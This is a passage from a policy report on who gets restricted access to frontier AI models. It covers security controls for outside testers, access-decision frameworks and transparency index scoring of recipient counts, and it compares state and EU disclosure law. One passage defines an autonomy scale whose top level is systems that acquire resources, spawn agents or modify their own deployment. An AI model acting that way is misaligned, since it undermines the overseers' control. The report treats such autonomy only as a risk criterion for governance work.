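Identity checks are most useful against impostors and do less to stop someone with a legitimate reason to be near the model, such as the contractor in the Mythos case. Giving each contractor access only to the systems needed for the job, and watching for unusual use, would address that risk more directly. Serving LLaMA through an API, as Anthropic already did with Mythos, would have prevented its bulk copying. Better isolation from the internet is the obvious remedy for the break-ins that started at Irregular. The study's controls are mostly designed to stop people from taking or abusing the model, and none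 of them requires testers to keep it off the internet.

The missing entry for model manipulation is a more serious gap, because changing a model's internals is the type of access with the most high ratings. Isolated fine-tuning, which the study lists under jailbreaks, would help by keeping a tester's changes out of the version other people use. A developer could also keep a separate copy for the tester on the developer's own servers and delete it afterwards.

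Some controls conflict with what evaluators want. Session logs help a developer detect theft and misuse, but several developers have agreed not to keep evaluators' requests, partly to protect confidential tests. A developer could reduce the conflict by recording the volume and timing of requests without storing their content. These records would reveal bulk copying of answers, but not a single dangerous question put to a helpful-only model.

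### Proposals for deciding who gets what

Controls apply after a developer has decided to give access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that companies often made this decision in ad hoc and opaque ways, with little evidence. They credited Anthropic with including access controls in its safety policy, but noted that OpenAI, in its own policy, referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without saying who would qualify.

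One proposal is for each developer to write a *Responsible Access Policy*. At a minimum, the developer would measure what the model can do under different types of access, because the same model can be much more dangerous with fine-tuning than in a chat window. It would also assess the risks that different groups of users present, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. These commitments matter because a company may gain customers from wider access even when that access also helps criminals.

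An *Access Assessment Matrix* would display the results. Its rows are governments and their AI institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are a chat interface, an API for requests, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. Each of the 16 cells would show one of three verdicts: strong evidence that the access is safe and highly beneficial, a need for more research, or evidence that the risks might outweigh the benefits. The published example uses hypothetical values, so it recommends the format without recommending who should get which kind of access.

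Where the evidence is unclear, the developer could first watch how a group uses the model through a closely monitored API. It would review its decisions as models and users changed, and would be most cautious about downloadable weights. Kembery and Reed also wanted a long internal document, a published summary and a short memo for government. For each decision, the developer would state what would change its mind, so that a rejected applicant could argue about the evidence instead of guessing at the reason.

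The matrix distinguishes recipients by what they hold and, to some extent, by what kind of recipient they are. But one cell for "trusted auditors" covers both a well-defended organisation and one with shared passwords. The matrix also doesn't account for the number of recipients. Access that is safe for one auditor may be too risky for 200, as the breach arithmetic shows. A usable policy would need to limit the number of recipients in each cell and check each recipient's security. Anthropic's published criteria for cybersecurity users now meet some of these needs for one subject.

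MAIAM would move decisions about access from developers to independent bodies, such as national AI institutes. Its three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, would make access narrower and more conditional for systems that are more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful. An assessor would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates.

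Autonomy has its own scale from 0, for a system that only answers direct prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or modify its own deployment. A system at level 3 can act for extended periods with delegated authority. A moderately capable model at that level would be in the exploration tier based on capability alone, but its autonomy would push it towards the frontier tier, even if it were called a teaching tool. Only vetted organisations can use models in the frontier tier, and only for vetted purposes.

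The rule is hard to evade, but it could restrict a great deal. Many publicly sold AI products already work for long periods with little supervision, and the strongest general models of late 2026 would belong in the frontier tier on capability alone. Taken literally, the proposal would withdraw models that individuals now use every day. It would also require an independent body to make many technical judgements quickly. MAIAM describes regulators' thresholds as slow and coarse, and an independent body could become slow too.

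### The cost to smaller testers

Tight controls can keep out the testers whose independence makes their findings most valuable. A two-person group may have no security department and no money for staff screening or a formal assessment. Hurel and colleagues accept that strict access policies have already limited independent research, and repeat a warning that such policies could centralise power. Kembery and Reed list the harms of giving too little access as delayed safety research, lost uses of the models and less equal influence over them. Whoever controls a short list of recipients also gains commercial and political influence.

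Excluding small testers does not necessarily make the system safer, because it sends more work to a few established evaluators. Each then holds models from more developers, so a failure at one affects more companies. The RUSI study had already named Irregular as an example of a specialist evaluator, and Irregular's experience suggests that a tester's professional standing does not guarantee safe testing.

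Short, shallow access is a more promising way to include small groups. If 50 recipients each have a 1% yearly risk of a breach, adding another equally careful recipient for a year raises the chance of at least one breach by 0.6 percentage points. Adding a less secure tester with a 3% yearly risk would raise it by 1.8 points over a year, but by only about 0.15 points over one month. The less secure tester can therefore add less risk than the careful one if its account closes on time.

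This argument covers testers who work through an API. It does not justify giving weights to a group that cannot protect them, because even one leaked copy cannot be recovered when the group's access expires. The developer can instead run a secure environment for the tester to work in, which spares the tester most of the expense. However, the developer may then be able to watch the tests, and the tester relies on the company it is assessing for equipment as well as permission. An independent host could avoid these problems, but it would become another shared point of failure.

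MAIAM partly addresses the problem by requiring access for auditors and adversarial testers, as a separate class, in both of its upper tiers. But a separate class helps small groups only if the admission rules vary with the kind of access each tester gets. Two-factor log-ins, short access periods and a duty to report incidents are reasonable demands on anyone who uses a restricted API. Personnel screening and a full security assessment are easier to justify for people who can copy or change the model. Applying these heavier requirements to everyone would exclude many independent testers for a small gain in security, particularly if contractors and shared suppliers remained less well protected.

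## What developers disclose about recipients, and what the law asks

To estimate the total risk of leaks from a developer's recipients, outsiders need to know roughly how many there are, but few developers publish the number. The most systematic attempt to collect these numbers from developers is one item in an annual scorecard of AI companies.

### The Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities have scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies and 100 items, each worth one point or none. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025),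 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. The findings predate Project Glasswing and the other large access programmes of 2026.

### The item on specialised access

Item 40, "Specialized access", covers early access, subsidised access and deeper access, such as access to unpublished weights or checkpoints. To earn the point, a developer must disclose whether it gives any of these. If it does, it must also report the number of users by sector. Stanford CRFM asks for this count "across academia, industry, non-profits, and governments, to one significant figure".

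Rounding to one significant figure keeps counts below 10 exact but makes larger ones rough. A developer with 149 recipients in a sector could report 100, and one with 150 could report 200, so a published figure can be wrong by about a third. Readers could still tell five recipients from 50, but a developer whose programme grew from 160 members to 240 would report 200 both times.

The index is clearer about rounding than about whether to count people or organisations. Its model answer mixes the two, listing 250 academics, no industry or non-profit affiliates, and two government entities. The criterion refers to "users", which could mean either. An organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier can have up to 75 users, so the choice of unit could change a count by a factor of 75.

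The item also does not require separate figures for each kind of access. A developer may count a student with subsidised API use and an academic testing an unpublished checkpoint together, as two academics.

Three other items in the index deal with outsiders, and it is easy to confuse them with this one:

| Item | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Where to apply for free use, how the developer selects people and how soon it decides, or a statement that it gives no credits |
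| Specialized access | The number of recipients in each sector, or a statement that there are none |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | The names of outside evaluators that tested the model before release, the terms of their work and any payments |
| External risk evaluation | The number of parties of each type under contract to evaluate risks, before or after release |

The credits item is about the procedure for awarding research credits. OpenAI publishes the size of its credits but got no point, because the scorers found no clear selection criteria or timetable for decisions. The enterprise AI company Writer got the point by stating that it had no researcher programme. The last item in the table also requires numbers, but it covers evaluators under contract, who may have tested only the public model. None of the four items covers a government agency that buys the released model on ordinary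 terms.

### How companies answered

The table below gives the answers from IBM and Writer, which have the two highest overall scores, and from the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists each model in the table as its company's flagship.

| Company and model | Point | Answer on specialised access |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Numbers for early and subsidised access, and one named recipient of early checkpoints |
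| Amazon, Nova Premier | Yes | None given |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | Named evaluators, without totals |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | Two government testers, and an unstated number of customers |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | "A small set" of outside groups, and a government body |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | About 10 customers, with about two users each |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | A link to the licence for its downloadable weights |

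IBM's answer is by far the most detailed. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that two organisations that run public model rankings and two security testers used Granite early through an API, and that seven commercial partners received the weights before launch. After release, four companies and 66 academics at a laboratory IBM runs with MIT had subsidised access. IBM also gave early checkpoints to Red Hat, which is hardly an outside recipient because it is an IBM subsidiary.

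IBM gives the sector of each ranking organisation and tester, so a reader can count 67 recipients in academia and 14 in industry, or fewer if some of the subsidised companies were also launch partners. IBM did not mention non-profits or governments, although the criterion names both. The scorers awarded the point even though readers have to assume that both of those figures are zero.

Amazon earned the same point by denying, in one sentence, that it gave specialised access to its Nova models. But elsewhere in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon lists seven outside organisations that evaluated Nova Premier before its release, including METR, Deloitte and the security company ActiveFence. Testing a model before release normally requires early access, which the item explicitly covers. Amazon may have understood the question to be about research programmes, or its own staff may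 have run some of the tests for the evaluators. Otherwise the answers conflict, and the scorers did not comment on this.

Writer, by contrast, gave a number but received no credit. It first mentioned only "select customers", then added an estimate of about 10 customers, which implies around 20 users. The scorers objected that it had not given figures by sector. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* also shows that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a university-run ranking of models, had evaluated the model before release, which Writer left out of its answer on specialised access. The scorers were right that the count was incomplete, but readers still learn more from it than from Amazon's denial.

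OpenAI's answer and the accompanying evidence list five organisations that tested o3 or the smaller o4-mini: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security evaluator now called Irregular. The scorers withheld the point because they could not tell whether the list was complete. It was probably incomplete, since OpenAI had also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to o3 and did not mention them in its answer.

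Google disclosed that its testers received the model early and could turn its safety filters down or off. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the testers included civil society groups and companies, designed their own tests and were paid for their time. Google did not name them and said it does not disclose "exact numbers" of contracted testers.

Of these companies, only Anthropic argued that the number was not worth publishing. It did supply one of the four sector figures, saying that the two government institutes were its only government partners with early access to Claude 4. For customers, it said it was "unable to provide the exact statistics", although the item requires only a rounded number. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company added that it was unclear how a count of early customers "reflects how responsible we are being". Anthropic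 justified many other refusals in the report by saying that the information was proprietary, but it did not do so here.

Meta's answer in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* is about access that anyone can get by accepting the Llama licence. Partners may still have received the weights before Meta published them, as IBM's seven launch partners did with Granite.

### What else is public

Most other public documents either name recipients without giving a total or give a total without breaking it down by sector. System cards name evaluators, but developers rarely say that the list is complete, so readers can establish only a minimum number. Announcements of trusted-access programmes give more information about totals. Anthropic published Glasswing's size as it grew, but named only some members at launch. OpenAI named security companies that use its cyber models to serve clients, but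 did not name the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol at the time.

An attempt to fill in the index's four sectors for Anthropic in 2026 shows how much is missing:

| Sector | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Academia | Some safety researchers with free credits, number unclear |
| Industry | Most of Glasswing's roughly 200 members, plus later entrants to the Cyber Verification Program |
| Non-profits | At least two, METR and the Linux Foundation |
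| Government | At least two, the American and British testing institutes, though not for every model |

Only the industry count is accurate to one significant figure, and even that depends on how many Glasswing members are non-profits or public bodies and how many organisations have joined since June. Anthropic presumably has all of these numbers, because it reviews applications to its cybersecurity programme and issues the credits itself. Collecting them would take little work, though it may have other reasons for not publishing them.

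Recipients and governments publish little that would fill the gaps in what developers disclose. CAISI's published total of evaluations, for example, does not show how many models each company supplied. Some companies announce that they have joined an access programme, but they are probably the ones that want publicity.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. xAI (2025) states that its safety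 framework complies with the law.

The law does not require the company to name these evaluators or say how many there were. A sentence saying that outside experts had tested the model for biological risks might be enough to comply. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why.

SB 53 also treats evaluators differently from other recipients. Giving a model to an outside party mainly for help developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment, so a developer can send a checkpoint to METR without publishing a report. Giving a model to selected companies for their own work probably does count. The developer running a programme like Glasswing would therefore have to publish a report on the model, but would not have to name the companies or say how many there are.

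The duty to report serious incidents reveals little more about recipients. Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, as the press described it, would not meet that test.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident rather than California's 15 days. The New York law does not require a count of recipients either.

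The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside evaluation, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. The report must include any available reports from independent evaluators or explain why the company used none. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

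After release, a signatory must also give free access to an "adequate number" of independent evaluators and publish the criteria for choosing them. This is the closest any of the three comes to a rule on the number of recipients. But the code does not define an adequate number or require the company to publish the number it chooses. The public gets at most a summary of the company's report to the AI Office, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know of evaluators that the public does not.

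None of the three requires a sector count. All of them focus on evaluators, so a company with one evaluator and 200 early customers would have to describe its use of the evaluator but could leave out the number of customers. The index's 2023 edition influenced the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The item on specialised access has not influenced legislation in the same way, so a developer that declines to answer it loses one point out of 100 but does not break any law.

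### Does the index reward paperwork?

The best-known criticism of the index dates from its first edition. Lambert (2023) and three colleagues argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product in a prescribed format. A company could therefore raise its score by hiring people to write a document for every item, without changing how it behaves. Research groups and new companies cannot afford this, so the index would favour large incumbents. The critics also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target.

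Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model from an open research project. They said it had lost points for information that was in its published paper, and for lacking policies that make sense only for a commercial service. They scored it at 87%. The critics were not neutral, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, but readers can check whether the paper contains the information.

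"The Foundation Model Transparency Index" had already acknowledged in 2023 that companies can game transparency. The 2025 edition revised the items and raised the standard for several of them to make the disclosures useful. These changes address part of the critics' complaint, although Stanford CRFM does not present them as a reply. The results also count against the prediction that large incumbents would do best. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google, scored well above it, and developers of open-weight models outscored the others on average. However, the 2025 edition also found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. It concluded that effort has a large influence on scores, which is much of what the critics had alleged.

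For the item on evaluation before release, the index gives a sample answer in which METR controls the publication of its results but must first show them to the developer. In its report, the developer Writer repeats this text almost word for word, replacing METR's name with that of the Berkeley leaderboard, and it earned the point. The scorers were assessing whether Writer had disclosed the required facts. Its statement may be true, but copied wording is weak evidence that anyone had checked those facts.

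The same objection applies to the specialised-access item. Writer could probably have earned the point by sorting its 10 customers into sectors and reporting some counts of zero, though this would have told readers little more. Amazon earned the point with a denial, even though its other answers contradict it.

The item has one advantage over those that reward a description of a policy, because other evidence can show that a number is wrong. If a developer reports no non-profit recipients and METR then publishes a test of its unreleased model, anyone can see the error. The scorers could compare each company's count with the evaluators it names elsewhere in its report and withhold the point when the two conflict. This check would have led them to question Amazon's answer, and they could have asked Writer about the Berkeley leaderboard.

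This would make the counts more accurate but would not address the critics' more basic complaint that the index scores transparency without regard to the purpose of each disclosure. Anthropic's objection to counting early customers is a narrower version of that complaint.

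## Why count recipients by sector

Anthropic declined to count its early customers partly because it did not see how the number would reflect its sense of responsibility. The number would indeed be a poor measure of that. A developer with ten recipients may choose them carelessly, and one with 500 may check every application. But a count has another purpose, which is to let outsiders see how widely a restricted model has spread and who gains from it. The argument for publishing one runs as follows:

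1. Specialised access creates risks for the public and gives recipients an advantage.
2. The size of those risks and advantages depends on how many recipients there are and what kinds of organisation they are.
3. Outsiders have no other way to find this out.
4. A count by sector would reveal it at little cost to security or privacy.

Developers should therefore publish a sector count.

### How well the premises hold

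Both the risk and the advantage to recipients depend on the kind of access. A stolen log-in for a helpful-only model is dangerous, while stolen research credits only give a thief access that anyone can buy. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, whereas a free ChatGPT subscription gives little advantage. There is therefore good reason to count recipients of early access, weaker safeguards and deeper inspection, but little reason to count recipients of discounts. A single total for all of them, which the Transparency Index allows, would also be hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI has offered free subscriptions to tens of thousands of academics, who would far outnumber its outside evaluators.

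The number of recipients clearly matters, but the value of knowing their sector is less certain. Kembery and Reed point out that user groups differ in their goals, resources, time and skill at drawing out a model's abilities, but users within a sector can differ too, since a large bank and a three-person start-up both belong to industry. Sector seems a better guide to who benefits than to who leaks. Academics usually publish what they learn, companies usually keep it for their own use, and governments may do either. The two best-known leaks are too few to rank the sectors by risk. LLaMA leaked after Meta gave it to researchers, and outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a supplier.

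Outsiders can learn a little without a count, because developers name their best-known evaluators and journalists notice when one of them loses access. The press covered the British institute's exclusion in September, and a month later Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing. But few reporters would notice if a university laboratory lost access.

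A full list of names would be more informative than a count, because readers could sort the names into sectors themselves. A count has the advantage of revealing less, so the case for it depends heavily on the premise that reporting it has few downsides. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* treats the downsides of transparency as an open question. Gathering the figures should be easy, but whether publishing them would endanger anyone depends on how detailed they are and how soon they appear.

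### Two developers with 80 recipients each

Suppose two developers, both invented for this example, publish these counts:

| | Companies | Academic groups | Government agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Developer B | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |

The two programmes have similar totals but different mixes of recipients. Companies make up three-quarters of A's recipients and a quarter of B's, while B has more than three times as many academic groups as A. The natural guess is that A runs a commercial trial or a defence programme like Glasswing, and that B mainly supports research. If early use of A's model is worth money, 60 companies have an advantage over competitors without access.

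The reader learns less about leaks from the count. If every recipient independently has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 55% for each developer. B's risk would be higher if academic groups protected their access less well than companies do, but the count contains no evidence on whether they do.

Now suppose that both developers also report the kind of access, and that each recipient has only one kind:

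| | Early, with safeguards | Filter-free | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: companies | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| A: academic groups | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| A: agencies | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B: companies | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| B: academic groups | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| B: agencies | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The guess about research now looks wrong, or at least too simple. Nearly all of B's academic groups just get the ordinary product a little early. Only two can use a model without filters, and none can look inside one. At A, 12 of the 15 academic groups can use a model without filters or look inside it, so A probably does more for research on dangerous abilities or on how models work. B also gives filter-free models to 15 companies, compared with two at A. All five of A's agencies have filter-free models, as safety testers would need, while most of B's agencies may just be trying out a product.

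The kind of access also affects the estimate of risk. B gave 19 recipients access without filters and A gave 11, so a thief would have more places to get unfiltered answers from B's model. But A's eight recipients with deeper access could do more lasting harm if their access lets them copy or alter the model. Neither developer is clearly safer, but a reader can now see what to ask each of them, which was impossible with two identical totals.

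### A count of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

American officials already publish a sector count for a different kind of restricted access. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organisations. Each access approval in the table allows one person to work with these materials at one organisation.

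| Type of organisation | Organisations | Access approvals | Approvals per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 3,517 | 43 |
| State or local government | 66 | 972 | 15 |
| Commercial | 39 | 1,221 | 31 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 89 |
| Private non-profit | 12 | 752 | 63 |
| Total | 230 | 9,225 | 40 |

Federal bodies are 13% of the organisations but hold 30% of the approvals, while state and local laboratories are 29% of the organisations and hold 11% of the approvals. An AI developer that reported only the number of organisations in each sector could similarly make a sector with a few very large users look unimportant.

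The programme keeps the names and locations of the organisations in a secure database, and its annual report contains only numbers. The report gives exact figures even when they are very small. For example, eight organisations have laboratories at the highest level of containment, of which five are federal, two are academic and one is a private non-profit.

Readers can also follow changes over time. In 2024 the programme approved seven new organisations and three withdrew, raising the total from 226 to 230. It had been 291 in 2015. The same report records nine losses of material and no thefts, so readers can compare the number of incidents with the number of organisations. That comparison would be useful for AI too, because three leaks among 200 recipients would suggest better security than three among ten.

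These figures are more reliable than an AI developer's count would be, because the programme keeps the register itself and carried out 196 inspections in 2024, whereas a developer would be counting its own recipients with nobody to check. The programme still shows that exact counts by sector are practical even for very dangerous materials, and that a regulator can publish them without publishing names.

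### Reports of secret demands for data

AI developers themselves provide a less encouraging precedent. A national security letter is a demand from the US government, usually the FBI, for limited records about a company's customers, and it typically forbids the company to disclose that it received one. The law allows companies to publish the number of these letters, and of secret surveillance orders, only in bands. The text of the statute on FindLaw gives them four options:

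| Width of band | Frequency | What the company may separate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters and different types of order | None for letters; 180 days for orders, or 540 for the first on a new service |
| 500 | Twice a year | Letters and different types of order | None for letters; 180 days for orders, or 540 for the first on a new service |
| 250 | Twice a year | Nothing; one combined total | None |
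| 100 | Once a year | Nothing; one combined total | One year |

A company that wants narrower bands has to give up the breakdown by type, and for the narrowest it must also wait a year.

The published ranges show very little about the true numbers. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives 0–99 national security demands for 2024. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 0–249 for the second half of 2025. AT&T's *Transparency Report* gives 0–499 letters for the same half-year, and Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* gives the same range for every half-year from July 2021 to June 2026. Verizon's true number could have risen from 1 to 499 during those five years without changing the published range.

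The companies publish more precise counts when the law permits it. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two ordinary government requests for the content of users' conversations and 20 for other account data. OpenAI received 75 for content and 224 for other data. Both companies published these exact numbers, so they evidently do not regard small counts as dangerous in themselves.

Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, tested how much the public can learn from such reports. They collected reports from 55 American companies, 41 of which had data on the letters. The great majority of companies were in the lowest band, and only telephone companies, Apple and Google reported higher ones. Still, for the years after 2013, the sum of all the companies' band midpoints rose and fell roughly in line with the government's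 totals, with a correlation of 0.77 out of a possible 1.

Their findings about errors are more worrying. The US government publishes its own statistics each year, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released those for 2025 in April (ODNI, 2026). One official report put the number of requests made through these letters in 2021 at 39,214, which was wrong, while another put it at 31,825. An official figure for 2019 was 19,601 when it should have been 19,061. The researchers found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either discrepancy before they reported it. Current and former officials told them that the legal definitions were sometimes vague, that agencies counted in different ways, and that the tracking system was not designed for counting the letters.

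Bellon and colleagues concluded that published totals can deter abuse only if outsiders can understand the data and someone regularly checks it. They found errors by comparing two reports on the same subject. Readers could check AI developers' counts of government recipients in the same way if testing institutes published how many developers gave them unreleased models.

### Rules for counting

The same recipients can produce very different sector totals under different counting rules. Kembery and Reed want companies to define terms such as "research organisations" and "trusted third-parties" clearly enough for outside watchdogs to tell when a company breaks its own procedures. A sector count needs similarly clear definitions, and several cases are hard to classify.

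A developer should report both how many organisations and how many people have access. The number of organisations is the better measure of who has an advantage, while the number of people with log-ins is more relevant to leaks. The select-agent programme handles overlaps sensibly by counting both people (8,902) and approvals (9,225), which differ because some people have approval at more than one organisation.

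A subcontractor counts as a recipient if its staff can send requests to the model. Accenture and KPMG use OpenAI's cybersecurity models on behalf of clients, so they are recipients and their clients are not. If a recipient's contractor has its own log-ins, the developer should count it separately, under the contractor's own sector. The developer should also list any supplier that reaches the model from the supplier's own systems on a separate line, because that supplier adds a route for leaks.

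**National laboratories.** Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, but the University of California runs it. The select-agent programme defines a federal body as part of a federal agency, which does not clearly settle whether the laboratory is one. Under a rule that counts recipients by who directs the work, the laboratory would be a government recipient when it uses a model for the department's programmes. A professor who uses a university account for independent research would count under academia. State universities are easier to classify because the programme treats them as academic, even though governments largely fund them.

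A university spin-off counts as a company once it is a separate business that uses the model for its own products, even if all its founders are professors. If the spin-off and the professors' old laboratory both have access, they count as two recipients. They count separately even if they share an account, because sharing makes the access harder to control.

Developers should report everyone who had access at any time during the reporting period, along with how many gained it, how many lost it and how many still have it. The select-agent programme can sensibly count organisations on 31 December because registration usually lasts three years, but early access to an AI model may last only days or weeks, so a year-end count could miss it. Reporting gains and losses could also reveal interruptions. If British testers regained access this autumn, a year-end count would not show that they had lost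 it.

A recipient with more than one kind of access, such as early access to a filter-free model, should appear once in the total and once under each kind. The columns will then add up to more than the total, and the developer should explain why. For example, the select-agent report lists 65 organisations with laboratories at containment level 2, 181 at level 3 and 8 at level 4. That makes 254 entries for 230 organisations, and a note explains the overlap.

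A developer should keep the same counting rules from year to year, whichever rules it chooses. Verizon's count of wiretap orders rose from 291 in the second half of 2025 to 598 in the first half of 2026. According to a footnote, the later report was the first to include renewals of existing orders, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase is real. Verizon could have avoided this by publishing the figure under both the old and new rules for one period.

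### Small numbers and attackers

A small count can reveal who a recipient is. An American developer that reports one government tester has practically named CAISI. This does little harm, because developers name CAISI themselves, but an intelligence agency or a power company may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The risk grows as the figures become more detailed. In the invented example, developer A gives filter-free models to only two companies, and people in the industry might guess which they are.

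Leaving out the sensitive figure does not always keep it secret. If A published its total of 80 recipients along with its counts of 60 companies and 15 academic groups, anyone could work out that the other five were agencies. Readers can also compare successive reports. If the number of agencies rises by one shortly after a ministry announces a partnership, the new recipient is easy to identify.

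Sector counts are of limited use to an attacker. A thief who learned that 15 of B's companies have filter-free models would still have to find out which ones, and recipients that announce their own membership are easier targets. A count broken down by kind of access could help a thief choose between developers, which is a reason for some caution about detail but a weak reason to publish nothing. The select-agent programme has published annual counts for ten years, so the regulators responsible for the laboratories it covers evidently consider the risk acceptable. Their decision does not prove that counts of AI recipients are harmless, because stealing a virus is very different from stealing a password.

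### Hidden uses and padded figures

Counting each kind of access separately, as in the second table for A and B, largely answers the complaint that a count hides how much access recipients have. The separate counts still do not show what recipients do with a model. An intelligence agency in the filter-free column could be testing the model's safeguards or using the model to break into foreign networks. A developer could add a column for purpose, but the developer would have to rely on what recipients chose to disclose.

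Developers could also distort the numbers. To look generous to researchers, a developer could give small credits to 100 academics, or count ten laboratories at one university as ten recipients. It could also count an industry consortium with 40 members as a single organisation to look cautious. Reporting credits separately would keep small grants from inflating the count of researchers. Counting each university as one organisation, and each consortium member that can use the model as another, would prevent the other two distortions. These rules work only if somebody checks that the developer has followed them.

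A developer that publishes information voluntarily can stop. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024, but not in 2025, how much computing power and energy it had used for training. A developer could likewise stop publishing its count of recipients by sector if the figures became embarrassing.

### Rounding, bands, delays and confidential names

The counts for A and B show how much information survives different ways of protecting small numbers. Each cell gives companies, academic groups and agencies, in that order:

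| Method | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 60; 15; 5 | 20; 50; 10 |
| One significant figure | 60; 20; 5 | 20; 50; 10 |
| Bands of 100 | 0–99; 0–99; 0–99 | 0–99; 0–99; 0–99 |
| Graduated bands | 50–199; 5–19; 5–19 | 20–49; 50–199; 5–19 |

The Transparency Index accepts counts rounded to one significant figure. This rounding obscures A's count of 15 academic groups, though nobody could identify the groups from that number, and leaves the count of five agencies exact, though it needs more protection.

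Bands of 100 protect everyone but make the two developers look identical. US law goes further for some of the government's own surveillance estimates, requiring officials to report any estimate below 500 as "fewer than 500", according to the official text from GovInfo. That may suit a system with tens of thousands of requests a year, but it would hide nearly everything about an AI developer with 80 recipients.

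Graduated bands work better because they are narrow for small numbers and wider for large ones. The bands in the table are 0, 1–4, 5–19, 20–49 and 50–199. They still show that A and B have different numbers of companies and academic groups, although their numbers of agencies now look the same. A sector with one recipient would appear as 1–4. Zero should have its own band, because whether a developer has any government recipients is often the most important thing to know. The developer would also have to give the total as a band, so that readers couldn't work out an exact figure by subtraction.

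A count published while outsiders are testing an unreleased model could reveal that a launch is near, or let readers match a new recipient to a recent announcement. Delaying publication by a few months would usually be enough to prevent this. The select-agent programme released its first set of figures, for 2015, on 30 June 2016, six months after the year ended, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016).

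A longer delay would make the count useless for current disputes. If developers published quarterly figures three months late, the first count for Glasswing would have appeared at the end of September 2026, shortly before Anthropic merged it into a broader programme. With the 540-day delay that applies to surveillance orders on new services, the public would have waited until September 2027 to learn about the members who joined on the first day.

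Rounding, bands and delays protect recipients, but they make errors and padding harder to detect. One solution is for developers to give the names to a regulator and publish only the bands. The regulator could confirm that each developer had sorted its recipients correctly, and could spot when several developers share a supplier, which no single developer can see. OpenAI did part of this in June, when it told the US government, but not the public, about its preview partners.

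The US government would be an awkward choice for this role, however. It has influenced who receives some models and may want to use them itself, so it could check the count but not credibly judge whether the selection was fair. Foreign recipients may also object to appearing on an American agency's list. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality would be a better choice, as long as it could publish its conclusions about the count without the developer's approval.
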